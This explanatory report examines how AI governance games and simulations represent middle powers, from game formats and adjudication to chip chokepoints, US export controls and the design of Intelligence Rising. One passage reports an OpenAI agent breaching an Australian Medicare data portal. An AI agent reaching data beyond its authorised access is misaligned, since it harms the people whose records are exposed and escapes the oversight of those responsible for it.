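# Modelling middle-power states in AI governance games and simulations

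## Middle powers, policy games and action spaces

In a policy game, people play governments, companies or other bodies and make choices that have consequences within a scenario. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* traces the method to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out battlefield manoeuvres. Governments, think tanks and AI safety groups now run games about artificial intelligence to explore how states might act as the technology advances. Designers usually give the United States and China full roles, while other governments tend to share a team, be represented only by the organiser, or be left out.

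Many of those other governments run middle powers. In AI, a middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the two great powers, the United States and China, in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. South Korea and the Netherlands are examples. There is also an older, competing definition, and a designer who uses it will build a different game.

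### Two definitions of a middle power

Scholars have never agreed on which states are middle powers. Teo (2023), in *The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour*, groups the definitions by material capabilities, identity and behaviour, and adds that these categories overlap. For someone designing a game, a state's capabilities and behaviour matter much more than its identity, which is roughly what its government calls itself.

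One way to define middle powers is to rank states by their resources and take those just below the top. In AI, the United States and China are clearly at the top. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of global GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. He counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European, and names the European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle AI powers.

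The behavioural definition comes from diplomacy. Cold War writers mostly defined middle powers by position, such as size or location. Later writers looked at conduct, which CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, describes as building coalitions on single issues such as peacekeeping or trade. The scholar Andrew Cooper called this "niche diplomacy". Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, argue that this history built three assumptions into the concept, that middle powers look outward to international affairs, work through multilateral bodies and act as good citizens. They doubt that the concept still describes real states.

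Six candidates show how far the definitions diverge. On resources all six qualify in AI, for different reasons:

- The United Kingdom has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and many scholars rank it as a great power in general, but it comes nowhere near the American or Chinese share of computing power.
- The Netherlands has ASML, the company whose machines print the most advanced chips.
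- South Korea is the world's second-largest semiconductor producer, as Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, notes, with a projected share of over 60 percent in memory chips.
- India's strength lies in engineers and software services more than in advanced hardware or frontier models.
- The United Arab Emirates has capital, energy and a growing stock of data centres.
- The European Union is not a state. It legislates on AI for its members, while 27 governments keep their own armies and intelligence services. A designer who seats both the Union and the Netherlands has to decide which of them speaks for ASML.

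Middle powers differ in how closely they match the older literature's picture of good international citizens that mediate and work multilaterally. The Netherlands comes close, having hosted the first global summit on responsible military AI in 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Britain convened the first AI safety summit that same year. India fits too, since on Tran's account it used its 2023 G20 chairmanship to shift the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development. South Korea's record is more mixed. Tran describes its main strategy as "delay and hedging": it obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing US equipment into their Chinese plants, at a time when more than half of Korean chip exports went to China. This was skilful, but hardly good citizenship. The Emirates, which have bargained one to one with the United States for chips, scarcely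 fit. The European Union is multilateral by construction, but unlike a mediator, it also writes binding law for foreign companies that want to sell in its market.

For a game, it is better to define middle powers by their resources than by their behaviour, because this leaves players free to choose how to act. A designer who starts from behaviour will assign a player the role of mediator, so the game's finding that middle powers mediate will only reflect its design. *A Balancing Act*, from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, quotes a description of the middle power as "a role in search of an actor", which applies almost literally to a policy game designed this way.

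### How a game runs

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a free-form AI game in enough detail to serve as the template. Players choose roles, or the facilitator assigns them. In some runs the facilitator briefed each player alone for 15 to 30 minutes, and in others the players did their own reading. The game lasts four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiate, then take actions hidden from the other players, then take public ones. The facilitator decides what the actions achieved, sometimes with the help of a random number, and starts the next turn with an update on the state of the world. Players should be realistic without being timid, and the rule of thumb is that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks only 10 percent likely. In a debrief at the end, the facilitator reveals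 what was secret, and players discuss how well their role did against its goals and where they disagreed with a ruling.

The adjudicator is the person, rule or program that makes those rulings, and in small games the facilitator often does this job too. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes free adjudication, which relies on professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, which follows rules and data fixed beforehand. In semi-rigid adjudication the adjudicator may overrule the rules, and in consensual adjudication the players and adjudicators agree on the result. The ministry also warns that an adjudicator can become a "dominant player". Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their own free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", his or her picture of how things work. If nobody plays a state, its behaviour in the game depends entirely on that picture.

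### Formats and purposes

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes of policy game. A decision game takes an hour or two. Participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why, and their answers usually have no consequences. NATO's handbook includes consequences in its definition of a wargame, so a decision game would presumably not qualify. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to a developing scenario and which a single facilitator can often run. Intelligence Rising, in which teams play two states and two AI companies, is an example. A full-scale wargame runs for days, sometimes for more than a week, and takes from months to over a year to plan. It needs note-takers, several facilitators and often a "white cell", a group that only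 adjudicates.

A matrix game is defined by its method more than its size. Players argue for their actions, opponents argue against them, and the quality of the arguments changes the odds of success. George Mason University's *Game Instructions* (2018) describe one written for a student exercise about the Baltic region. It has five teams: Russia with Belarus, the European Union, NATO, the United States, and a joint team of the Baltic states and Poland. On its turn, a team proposes one action using one instrument of power (diplomatic, informational, military or economic), gives reasons why it would work, and states the result it expects. Each other team then supports or opposes the action. The team rolls two dice, the facilitator adjusts the total for the strength of the arguments, and the action succeeds on seven or more. The chance of success is 58 percent with no adjustment, 72 percent with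 one point added, and 42 percent with one point subtracted. For a covert action, the team gives the facilitator a written note, and the other teams learn only that a covert action has taken place.

In principle, this format suits smaller states. Professional Wargaming (2016) lists among its attractions that all actors can take part equally, but cautions that a game won by argument may favour fluent speakers when players come from several countries. In the Baltic exercise, however, Russia acts both first and last in every round because of its power and its closeness to the region, while every other actor acts once.

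Size and method say little about what a game is for. Elizabeth Bartels, in work published by the research institute RAND in 2020, separated four purposes for policy games, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- System exploration draws out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it might develop.
- Alternative conditions means changing the circumstances in which players decide, and comparing what they do.
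- Innovation is the search for options outside the status quo.
- Evaluation means judging players' actions against a standard.

Which actors a game needs depends on its purpose. If experts explore a system from which South Korea is missing, their picture of it will be incomplete, and they may not notice. Testing whether a Korean seat changes anything is an alternative-conditions question, so it takes at least two versions of the same game, one with the seat and one without. South Korea's absence most directly limits games meant for innovation, since nobody is there to invent Seoul's options. An evaluation game may still work without a Korean player if the standard concerns only how Washington handled a crisis. Many AI games, including Intelligence Rising, are mainly for teaching, and a simplification that helps a class can mislead an analyst. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of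 Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones produce more specific hypotheses.

### What a player may attempt

The action space is everything a player is allowed to attempt. In a menu-based game, the player picks from a list, and each item can have a fixed effect. In an open-ended game, the player states any action and someone has to judge it. Many games combine the two. Under the George Mason rules, players receive sheets of sample actions and may also improvise "within reason". Some of the samples give smaller states plenty to do. Vietnam, for example, can call a conference to organise regional opposition to China or send fishing boats to spy on Chinese island-building.

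Menus of actions can make games easier to compare. Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across their free-form games and easier once they had structured part of the play, with AI research following a fixed tree of technologies. Open play also requires the adjudicator to rule on the spot about matters from chip exports to party politics. But a menu holds only the options the designer thought of. If the list for the Netherlands reads "join the American export controls", "decline to join" and "host a summit", no player can discover that the country might delay, demand concessions in return for joining, or quietly arrange a common position with Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands would then look passive in the game because the designer had left those options out.

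A middle-power player has a full action space when it has the same range of actions as the great-power players, including refusal, coalition, coercion and secret moves. These actions may still fail. For example, a Dutch player's threat of an embargo may not work, and in a well-run game that failure would be informative. A state with its own player may still lack a full action space, because a designer can limit that player to speeches.

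### Five ways to represent a state

| How the state appears | Who decides its conduct | How other players deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full player | Its own player or team | They bargain with it, threaten it or deceive it, and it can surprise them |
| Part of a joint team | Several governments that must settle on one move | They deal with the team as a unit |
| Non-player state | The adjudicator | They ask the adjudicator how it responds |
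| Background condition | The designer, before play starts | They plan around it |
| Absent | Nobody | They do not |

Real exercises do not always fit neatly into one row. In one of the free-form games that Avin and colleagues report, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. This made the Union a full player, but it was unrealistic because the Union has several presidents, none with the powers of the other two countries' presidents. In the George Mason exercise, the Baltic states and Poland share one turn per round and one speaker, but each member also has a sheet of national goals that it must hide even from its teammates. The team can therefore include disagreement between allies, though Latvia, for example, still cannot act without the others. NATO uses "non-player team" differently, to mean a group of people who play the opposing force but may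 work under the director's orders. Under the colour scheme that the UK Ministry of Defence suggests, friendly and allied forces are all blue, so a middle power allied to the sponsor can become indistinguishable from the sponsor's own side.

There is some reason to think that who decides a middle power's moves matters even when the facilitator is well informed. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices forecast poorly when researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. People who took on the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. An adjudicator who announces how India responds is relying on the first, less accurate method.

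The evidence is limited because a facilitator who must supply one government's reaction to one event has an easier task than someone forecasting a whole conflict. Assigning a player to a state does not guarantee a good portrayal either. Avin and colleagues noticed that many participants had some idea of what an American president wants but much less of what the head of an AI laboratory wants, and a player who knows nothing about Abu Dhabi could easily reduce the Emirati role to a caricature. Even so, the Hoover Institution, which is assembling an open archive of wargames, sees their main value in understanding the behaviour and choices that lead to an outcome, and a state without a player makes no choices of its own to study.

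## What limits a middle power's choices on AI

A player representing the Netherlands, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates can bargain only with what that country has, chiefly its share of the inputs to AI, its place in the chip supply chain, and the terms on which the United States lets it use American chips and models. Those terms changed several times in 2026, so a game written that January would have been out of date by the summer.

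### Compute, capital, energy and talent

Europe is the best-documented case. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the European Union has nearly 5 percent of the world's AI computing performance, about half of the share held outside the United States and China. This estimate is uncertain because the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers and captures government machines better than private ones. Even if the true share were double, the EU would still have less than China.

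European models were also 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones in late 2025, judging by the strongest model from the French company Mistral. Negele and colleagues give two reasons to take this lag seriously. A designer might otherwise reasonably ignore it in role-plays like those Avin and colleagues ran, where a turn represents one or two years. First, customers pay for the best model. By June 2025 OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year, while Mistral took in $30 million in the whole of 2024. Second, a gap of a few months may widen once leading models automate much of AI research. South Korea has done better than its resources suggest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Korean ministry's count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, though the Korean ones do not match the best.

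Capital explains much of the gap. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. European start-ups received only about 6 percent of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. Europeans do save, but their pension funds, which can wait years for a return, held assets worth 32 percent of GDP in 2022, compared with 142 percent in the United States.

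Even with enough money, a European player could not build data centres quickly. Negele and colleagues give an average approval time of about 48 months for a new European data centre, so a player who ordered one in the first year of a game would get permission to build it around the start of the fifth. European industry also paid 158 percent more for electricity than American industry did in 2023. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, has plenty of energy and capital but few frontier researchers. Its agreement with the United States could allow it to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about as many as five planned European gigafactories would hold in total.

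Continental Europe and Britain each employed about 8 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, while most of the rest worked in American organisations. Ownership complicates the British figure because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Negele and colleagues leave its models out of their European count for this reason. A game designer has to decide whether a British player can give DeepMind orders, and how the US government would respond if one tried.

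### The chip supply chain

American companies design most AI chips but rely on other countries to make them. Nvidia sends a design to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which prints it on silicon wafers using Dutch machines and chemicals that often come from Japan. Memory, much of it Korean, then goes into the same package as the processor. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning so few suppliers control them that a supplier can delay everyone downstream by withholding its product.

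The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them, factories could keep using the machines they already own, and a shortage would build over the following years as chipmakers failed to expand. Refusing to maintain the installed machines would hurt chipmakers much sooner. Developing a substitute would probably take many years. Nikon and Canon both spent billions on EUV and failed, and the laser alone has 457,329 parts.

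China's experience gives some idea of what an embargo achieves. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked EUV exports to China and later restricted some older deep-ultraviolet machines. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, responded by passing each wafer through its older machines several times, which is enough to make fairly advanced chips. Huawei reportedly produced about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas Chinese firms had imported about a million American ones in 2024. The embargo therefore slowed China considerably but did not stop it, and it gave Beijing a stronger reason to fund a domestic rival.

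Europe would find it much harder to use the same leverage against the United States. ASML depends on its American laser division, Cymer, and on a large American workforce. The United States also claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. Negele and colleagues sketch an extreme scenario, which they do not recommend, in which Europeans delay equipment deliveries to TSMC or deny it maintenance during a transatlantic dispute. They think this could violate the rule. Europe also relies on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. Export controls remain mainly a national matter within the EU, so the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, even if Brussels disagrees.

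Taiwan has the most powerful chokepoint but the least freedom to use it. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. If it stopped production, most of the supply of new AI chips would end within months, and competitors would need years to build replacement factories, which would also need ASML's machines. But if Taiwan's government cut off American customers, it would lose the support it most needs against China. Cutting off Chinese customers would risk retaliation from Beijing, possibly by force, and American rules already restrict what TSMC may sell them.

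South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC's processors need this memory to become finished AI chips, so a Korean embargo would hurt customers as soon as their stocks ran out. The memory should be easier to replace than lithography equipment because the American company Micron also makes it, although Micron could not replace Korean volumes quickly. China and the United States could both retaliate within weeks. China could buy fewer Korean chips, and the United States could withdraw the waivers that Samsung and SK Hynix rely on for their Chinese plants. As Tran recounts, the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might do so.

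Japan supplies chipmakers with wafers, chemicals and production equipment. Factories use chemicals continuously and some have a short shelf life, so an embargo on materials could take effect faster than one on machines. In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing on three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Korean factories kept running, their owners looked for other suppliers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A Japanese player who tried this against the United States would be immediately vulnerable to retaliation, because Noetra, a Japanese consortium developing AI for robotics, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

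Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their supply-chain chokepoints to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It says that even a cooperative effort among Europe, Japan and South Korea could lead Washington to threaten licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contracts or tariffs under Section 232, a national-security provision of American trade law. Negele and colleagues are more open to using the chokepoints in a measured way, mainly to deter coercion. They and Brookings disagree partly about whether a state can benefit from a threat that would be ruinous to carry out, which is a good question to put to players. Some strategists add that supply-chain leverage runs out as AI advances.

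### American rules on chips and models

The United States can cut off a model much faster than anyone can cut off the supply of chips. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A Dutch embargo would take years to affect an American data centre, whereas this order disrupted users in allied countries almost immediately.

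By July, the White House was choosing which companies could use the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). A "trusted partner" programme gives selected companies the most advanced models before their public release, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how the programme works.

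Washington can take away even a close ally's early access to new AI models, as Britain found in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted its own review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. About two weeks later the administration reversed itself, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Britain got its early access back.

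The rules on chip exports are more formal, but they have also been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries worldwide into tiers and also controlled some model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The rule capped chip exports even to most members of the European Union. South Korea secured a place in the top tier, but in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

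A replacement for part of this system took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, wanted to stop firms from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, as BIS (2026) explained. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

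- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by current standards. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so a Singaporean data centre may need a licence that its American-owned neighbour does not.
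- The bureau formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. Control over models now seems to rest more on individual orders and requests than on published rules.

Allies have offered different things in return for access. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres on a scale comparable to their own and to align their security standards with American ones. The Netherlands gave up sales to China. Britain has mainly contributed expertise, which Negele and colleagues think helped it obtain both testing access and a technology agreement with £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure.

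Washington has increasingly asked for loyalty as well. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026. The European Union joined in late June after France initially objected. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, described by Brookings. It would tell them that signing is a commitment they cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July, but the wording could also cover a project involving only Europe, Japan and Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

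Loyalty does not guarantee a middle power favourable treatment. In mid-November, officials from ten countries, including Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The new licence requirement for Singapore came into force the same week.

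Leicht's 2025 essay *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* offers a way to understand these reversals. If a great power sees AI mainly as a weapon, it restricts exports to a trusted circle, and middle powers have to become both indispensable and secure. If it sees AI more like oil, it wants to sell as much as possible, and middle powers mostly need a source of income. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its models while China spreads cheap ones. American policy since 2025 has contained elements of both approaches, so a game that fixes Washington's export stance at the start leaves out one of the main uncertainties other countries face.

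### Market access, information and convening

The European Union's largest source of leverage outside the chip industry is its market, which accounts for about 17 percent of world GDP. It can make access conditional, as it did when it required Switzerland to accept free movement of people. It can also regulate and expect global companies to follow its rules everywhere, because maintaining separate versions of a model is expensive. Most leading developers have signed the Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. This leverage weakens if companies decide that separate versions are worth maintaining, or if American trade pressure divides the member states. It may weaken faster if the US government stops treating access to the best American models as something to sell.

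A government also often depends on foreign developers to know what is happening. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system acting with some independence, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the government did not learn of this until September, so ministers were making AI policy for about three months without knowing about the breach. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". A simulation that gives the Australian player the same briefing as the American and OpenAI players at the start of every turn makes that player's job much easier than the real government's.

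Governments can reduce this dependence by building their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the initial budget of the EU AI Office. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 officials work on AI across the institute and its parent department. Germany has no equivalent body. But expertise does not remove the dependence, as the institute discovered in September. Segal adds that developers could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content moderation, without instruction from Washington.

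Britain is now trying to achieve through diplomacy what it cannot impose on its own. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure provisions are the ones that might have helped Australia. Convening talks takes few resources, and any country that chairs a suitable forum can do it, but the process is slow, and the United States and China can both refuse to sign or insist on weaker language. It may also delay action at home. Business Quarter reported in December, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated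 British AI bill.

### Four strategies and the swing states

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) groups the available strategies into four types. The first is to specialise in one part of the supply chain until others cannot do without it, as the Netherlands does through ASML. The difficulty is guessing which part will matter in the 2030s and then keeping hold of it. Chatham House regards Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss.

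The Emirates have chosen to align with one great power in return for chips, models and investment. Alignment is quick, and Abu Dhabi negotiated from a strong position. But an aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change. The June directive applied to foreign nationals in general, so being a valued partner gave no protection.

Sharing means pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other states. Chatham House's example is the European Union, and France shows how hard sharing is for a single member. France belongs to the Union's common programmes, supports Mistral as a national champion, and resisted joining Pax Silica before the Union signed. Member states compete over where to put new computing centres, and common taxes and budgets need unanimity. A game that represents the Union as one player leaves out these negotiations.

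Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips and American cloud services while also working with domestic firms such as SoftBank and funding Japanese-language models for government use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, make hedging easier because no supplier can switch them off remotely. But hedging takes a lot of technical skill and can make every supplier suspicious. If the State Department enforced the exclusivity in its draft letter, hedging between American and Chinese initiatives would become even harder.

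Like the behavioural definition of a middle power, these categories work better as descriptions of what a country has done than as roles for players, because a country can fit more than one. For example, the Netherlands both specialises and shares, and Japan hedges while signing American declarations.

Tran focuses on states that can still move between the great powers. A "technological swing state" has substantial technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on the whole system, and it has influence because it is not firmly committed to either side. Tran also argues that great powers may come to rely on states that can credibly audit, certify and mediate, because nobody can fully see inside an advanced AI model and great powers therefore cannot easily verify each other's systems or promises.

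Singapore is the clearest example of a middle power that works with different partners on separate issues, in its case the United States, China and the European Union. Its AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, has become a template for industry groups. Singapore can switch partners more easily than South Korea could, because standards and data services are easier to redirect than chip factories. India tries to shape how AI governance is debated, as it did when it chaired the G20.

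The case studies show that these governments are active and well connected, but give much less evidence that they changed what either great power did. Tran does not claim a full causal theory or assume that the states follow deliberate strategies. Singapore's reputation as a trustworthy regulator did not prevent the American licence requirement of November 2026. A game could explore whether Singapore influences the great powers by giving it its own player and seeing whether the American and Chinese teams ever ask it to verify anything.

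### The levers compared

Most of the levers available to middle powers affect chips not yet made or rules not yet agreed, whereas the American counter-moves can affect models and services already in use. The delays below show when other players would start to feel the effect. They are rough judgements, since neither Negele and colleagues nor Brookings gives substitution times for memory or materials.

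| Lever | Example | Delay | Cost to the user | Likely counter-move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to export lithography machines | Netherlands | Years, as factories fail to expand | Lost sales; a quarrel with a major customer or ally | US pressure through export rules, security and cloud services; Chinese trade retaliation and a faster domestic programme |
| Refuse to maintain installed machines | Netherlands | Weeks to months | The same, plus lasting damage to ASML's reputation | A claim that the refusal breaks US export rules; emergency efforts to service the machines without ASML |
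| Stop making advanced chips for a great power | Taiwan | Months | Loss of TSMC's main business and possibly of US protection | US withdrawal of support, or Chinese coercion |
| Withhold high-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Months, once stocks run down | Lost exports; exposed factories in China | Loss of US equipment waivers; a Chinese boycott; more orders for Micron |
| Withhold wafers or chemicals | Japan | Weeks to months | Customers look for other suppliers and may not return | Licence conditions on Nvidia chips; US tariffs |
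| Make market access conditional | European Union | Months to years | Fewer or later AI products; disputes among members | US trade pressure; separate European versions of products |
| Offer capital, energy and sites | UAE | Immediate in negotiations, years to build | Matching investment in the US; dependence on US technology | Slower licences or new security conditions |
| Test models and share the findings | United Kingdom | Weeks, if developers cooperate | Sustained funding and scarce experts | A US request that developers withhold new models |
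| Delay commitment and use several suppliers | Japan, Singapore | Immediate | Technical complexity; suspicion from each supplier | Demands for exclusivity; new licence requirements |
| Convene other governments | United Kingdom, India | A year or more | Political attention; slower domestic legislation | Refusal to sign, weaker wording or a rival forum |

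## Intelligence Rising: a game of two states and two companies

Players control almost none of these levers in Intelligence Rising, the best-documented AI strategy game. Its four teams normally play the United States, China and one technology company from each country, and the facilitator speaks for every other government. The designers started with a much larger set of actors, reduced it, and later explained why they thought the missing actors made little difference. Their explanation is a direct argument for leaving out middle powers, so it deserves a close look.

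### From many roles to four teams

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role-play about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, but Avin kept developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. For about two years they ran it as free play. Avin and colleagues report that some participants took roles in the governments, armed forces, diplomatic services and health ministries of various countries, while others played companies, campaign groups, the European Union or the United Nations. Players regulated AI products, enticed researchers to move to other countries and interfered with the supply of AI hardware, all of which a middle power might try.

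In 2019 the designers fixed the cast at eight characters: the American and Chinese presidents, each with a defence chief, and the chief executives of Alphabet and Tencent, each with the head of an AI laboratory. A five-day workshop in Oxford late that summer produced the first full set of rules. Avin and colleagues chose these roles to suit their questions, the first of which was how relations between "the two leading AI powers" affect the technology. CSER adds the practical reason that fixed roles made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run them. A small cast also keeps negotiation manageable, since four teams can form only six pairs, compared with 21 for seven teams.

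Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a more substantial reason in a footnote to their study of the game. They tried adding other teams in the early free-form sessions, but teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had the authority to govern it directly found few actions available and seldom changed the outcome much. The researchers add that a full-scale wargame with many more actors would probably be prudent, though the effect of adding them "may be marginal".

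This is a recollection of some trial sessions, and the footnote does not specify which actors took part or how often. Its description would fit both a campaign group and the Dutch government, but only the government licenses exports of lithography machines. The facilitator's view of small states will also have affected how they fared. The finding depends, too, on how the outcome is defined. If it means who builds the most advanced AI and whether that AI is safe, a Canadian team that kept its country independent throughout the crisis would not have changed it. The study does not compare games with and without a middle-power team.

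### A turn

Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. A session has four to six turns and lasts about four hours, including introductions and a closing discussion. As in the free-form games, the teams negotiate before they act, but here each team commits to just two policy actions, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together.

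Policy actions are open-ended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples in which the American government offers more visas to AI researchers, China bribes employees of Western firms for research secrets, and Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa. Europe appears in the last example only as a location for Alphabet's hubs. The limit of two actions forces a government to prioritise. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game's introductory slides for players, at least one of the two must be public. The other can be secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately.

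Each team also assigns its AI talent to research, openly or in secret. In the version used for the study, "talent" combines researchers, data and computing power. Research follows two tracks, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error. A breakthrough unlocks new products and capabilities, which change the team's scores. For example, completing a general language model adds a point of talent and unlocks automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power.

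Four scores describe a team's strength:

- Soft power is for shaping opinion, passing laws and attracting talent.
- Hard power is military force.
- Cyber power is for hacking other teams and for defending against them.
- The budget pays for talent or for raising the other scores.

A team wins if it keeps one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing one of two "transformative" technologies: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or a broad collection of AI services that together could do comparable work. Everybody loses if anyone develops either technology without enough safety research, or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at seven out of ten. In one example, it falls to two or three by the fourth turn, as AI products cause problems that nobody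 has dealt with and the two great powers act against each other.

A Dutch or Korean team added to the game would have almost no way to win. It would need to outscore a great power by three points or build AGI itself, and it would earn nothing for staying independent or holding a treaty together. None of the four scores measures whether a country is the only supplier of something. A Dutch team could still attempt an embargo as an open-ended action to reduce other teams' research capacity, but the facilitator would have to choose which Dutch score to test it against, and all of them would presumably be low.

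### From scores to odds

The facilitator resolves actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and a five or a six is a success. The player slides do not specify how many dice are rolled for a given score. In the 2019 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. As an illustration, suppose policy actions worked the same way, with one die for each point of the relevant score. Each die fails two times in three, so the chance that all *n* dice fail is (2/3)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

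| Dice rolled | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 7 | 94% | 74% |

The facilitator's ruling on how hard an action is matters far more to a weak team than to a strong one. If the action needs one success, a state with a score of two has a 56 percent chance and does fairly well against a state with a score of five. If it needs two, the smaller state's chance drops to 11 percent, while the larger state still succeeds more than half the time.

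Pooling would help weak teams a great deal under the same assumption. Two states with two points each would roll four dice and succeed at an easy action 80 percent of the time, close to the great power's 87 percent. The game allows similar cooperation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe laboratories and states using an action to pool their cyber power against an expected attack. But middle powers cannot form a coalition when no one plays them.

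### What the study of 43 games is based on

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on almost 200 hours of play in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who designed the game and helped write the study, facilitated all the games. Each separately listed the lessons and recurring patterns he remembered. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, then led a session in which the three grouped their answers. To help them remember, they could also consult forms filled in after 17 of the games and reports written for clients on about a quarter of the 43.

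The results are mostly reported in phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games", with few counts, so the study cannot support fine distinctions of frequency. The facilitators had also been comparing notes for years, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had not. They acknowledge this, as well as their influence on the stories they were reporting. The study is most useful as an account of what experienced facilitators saw repeatedly.

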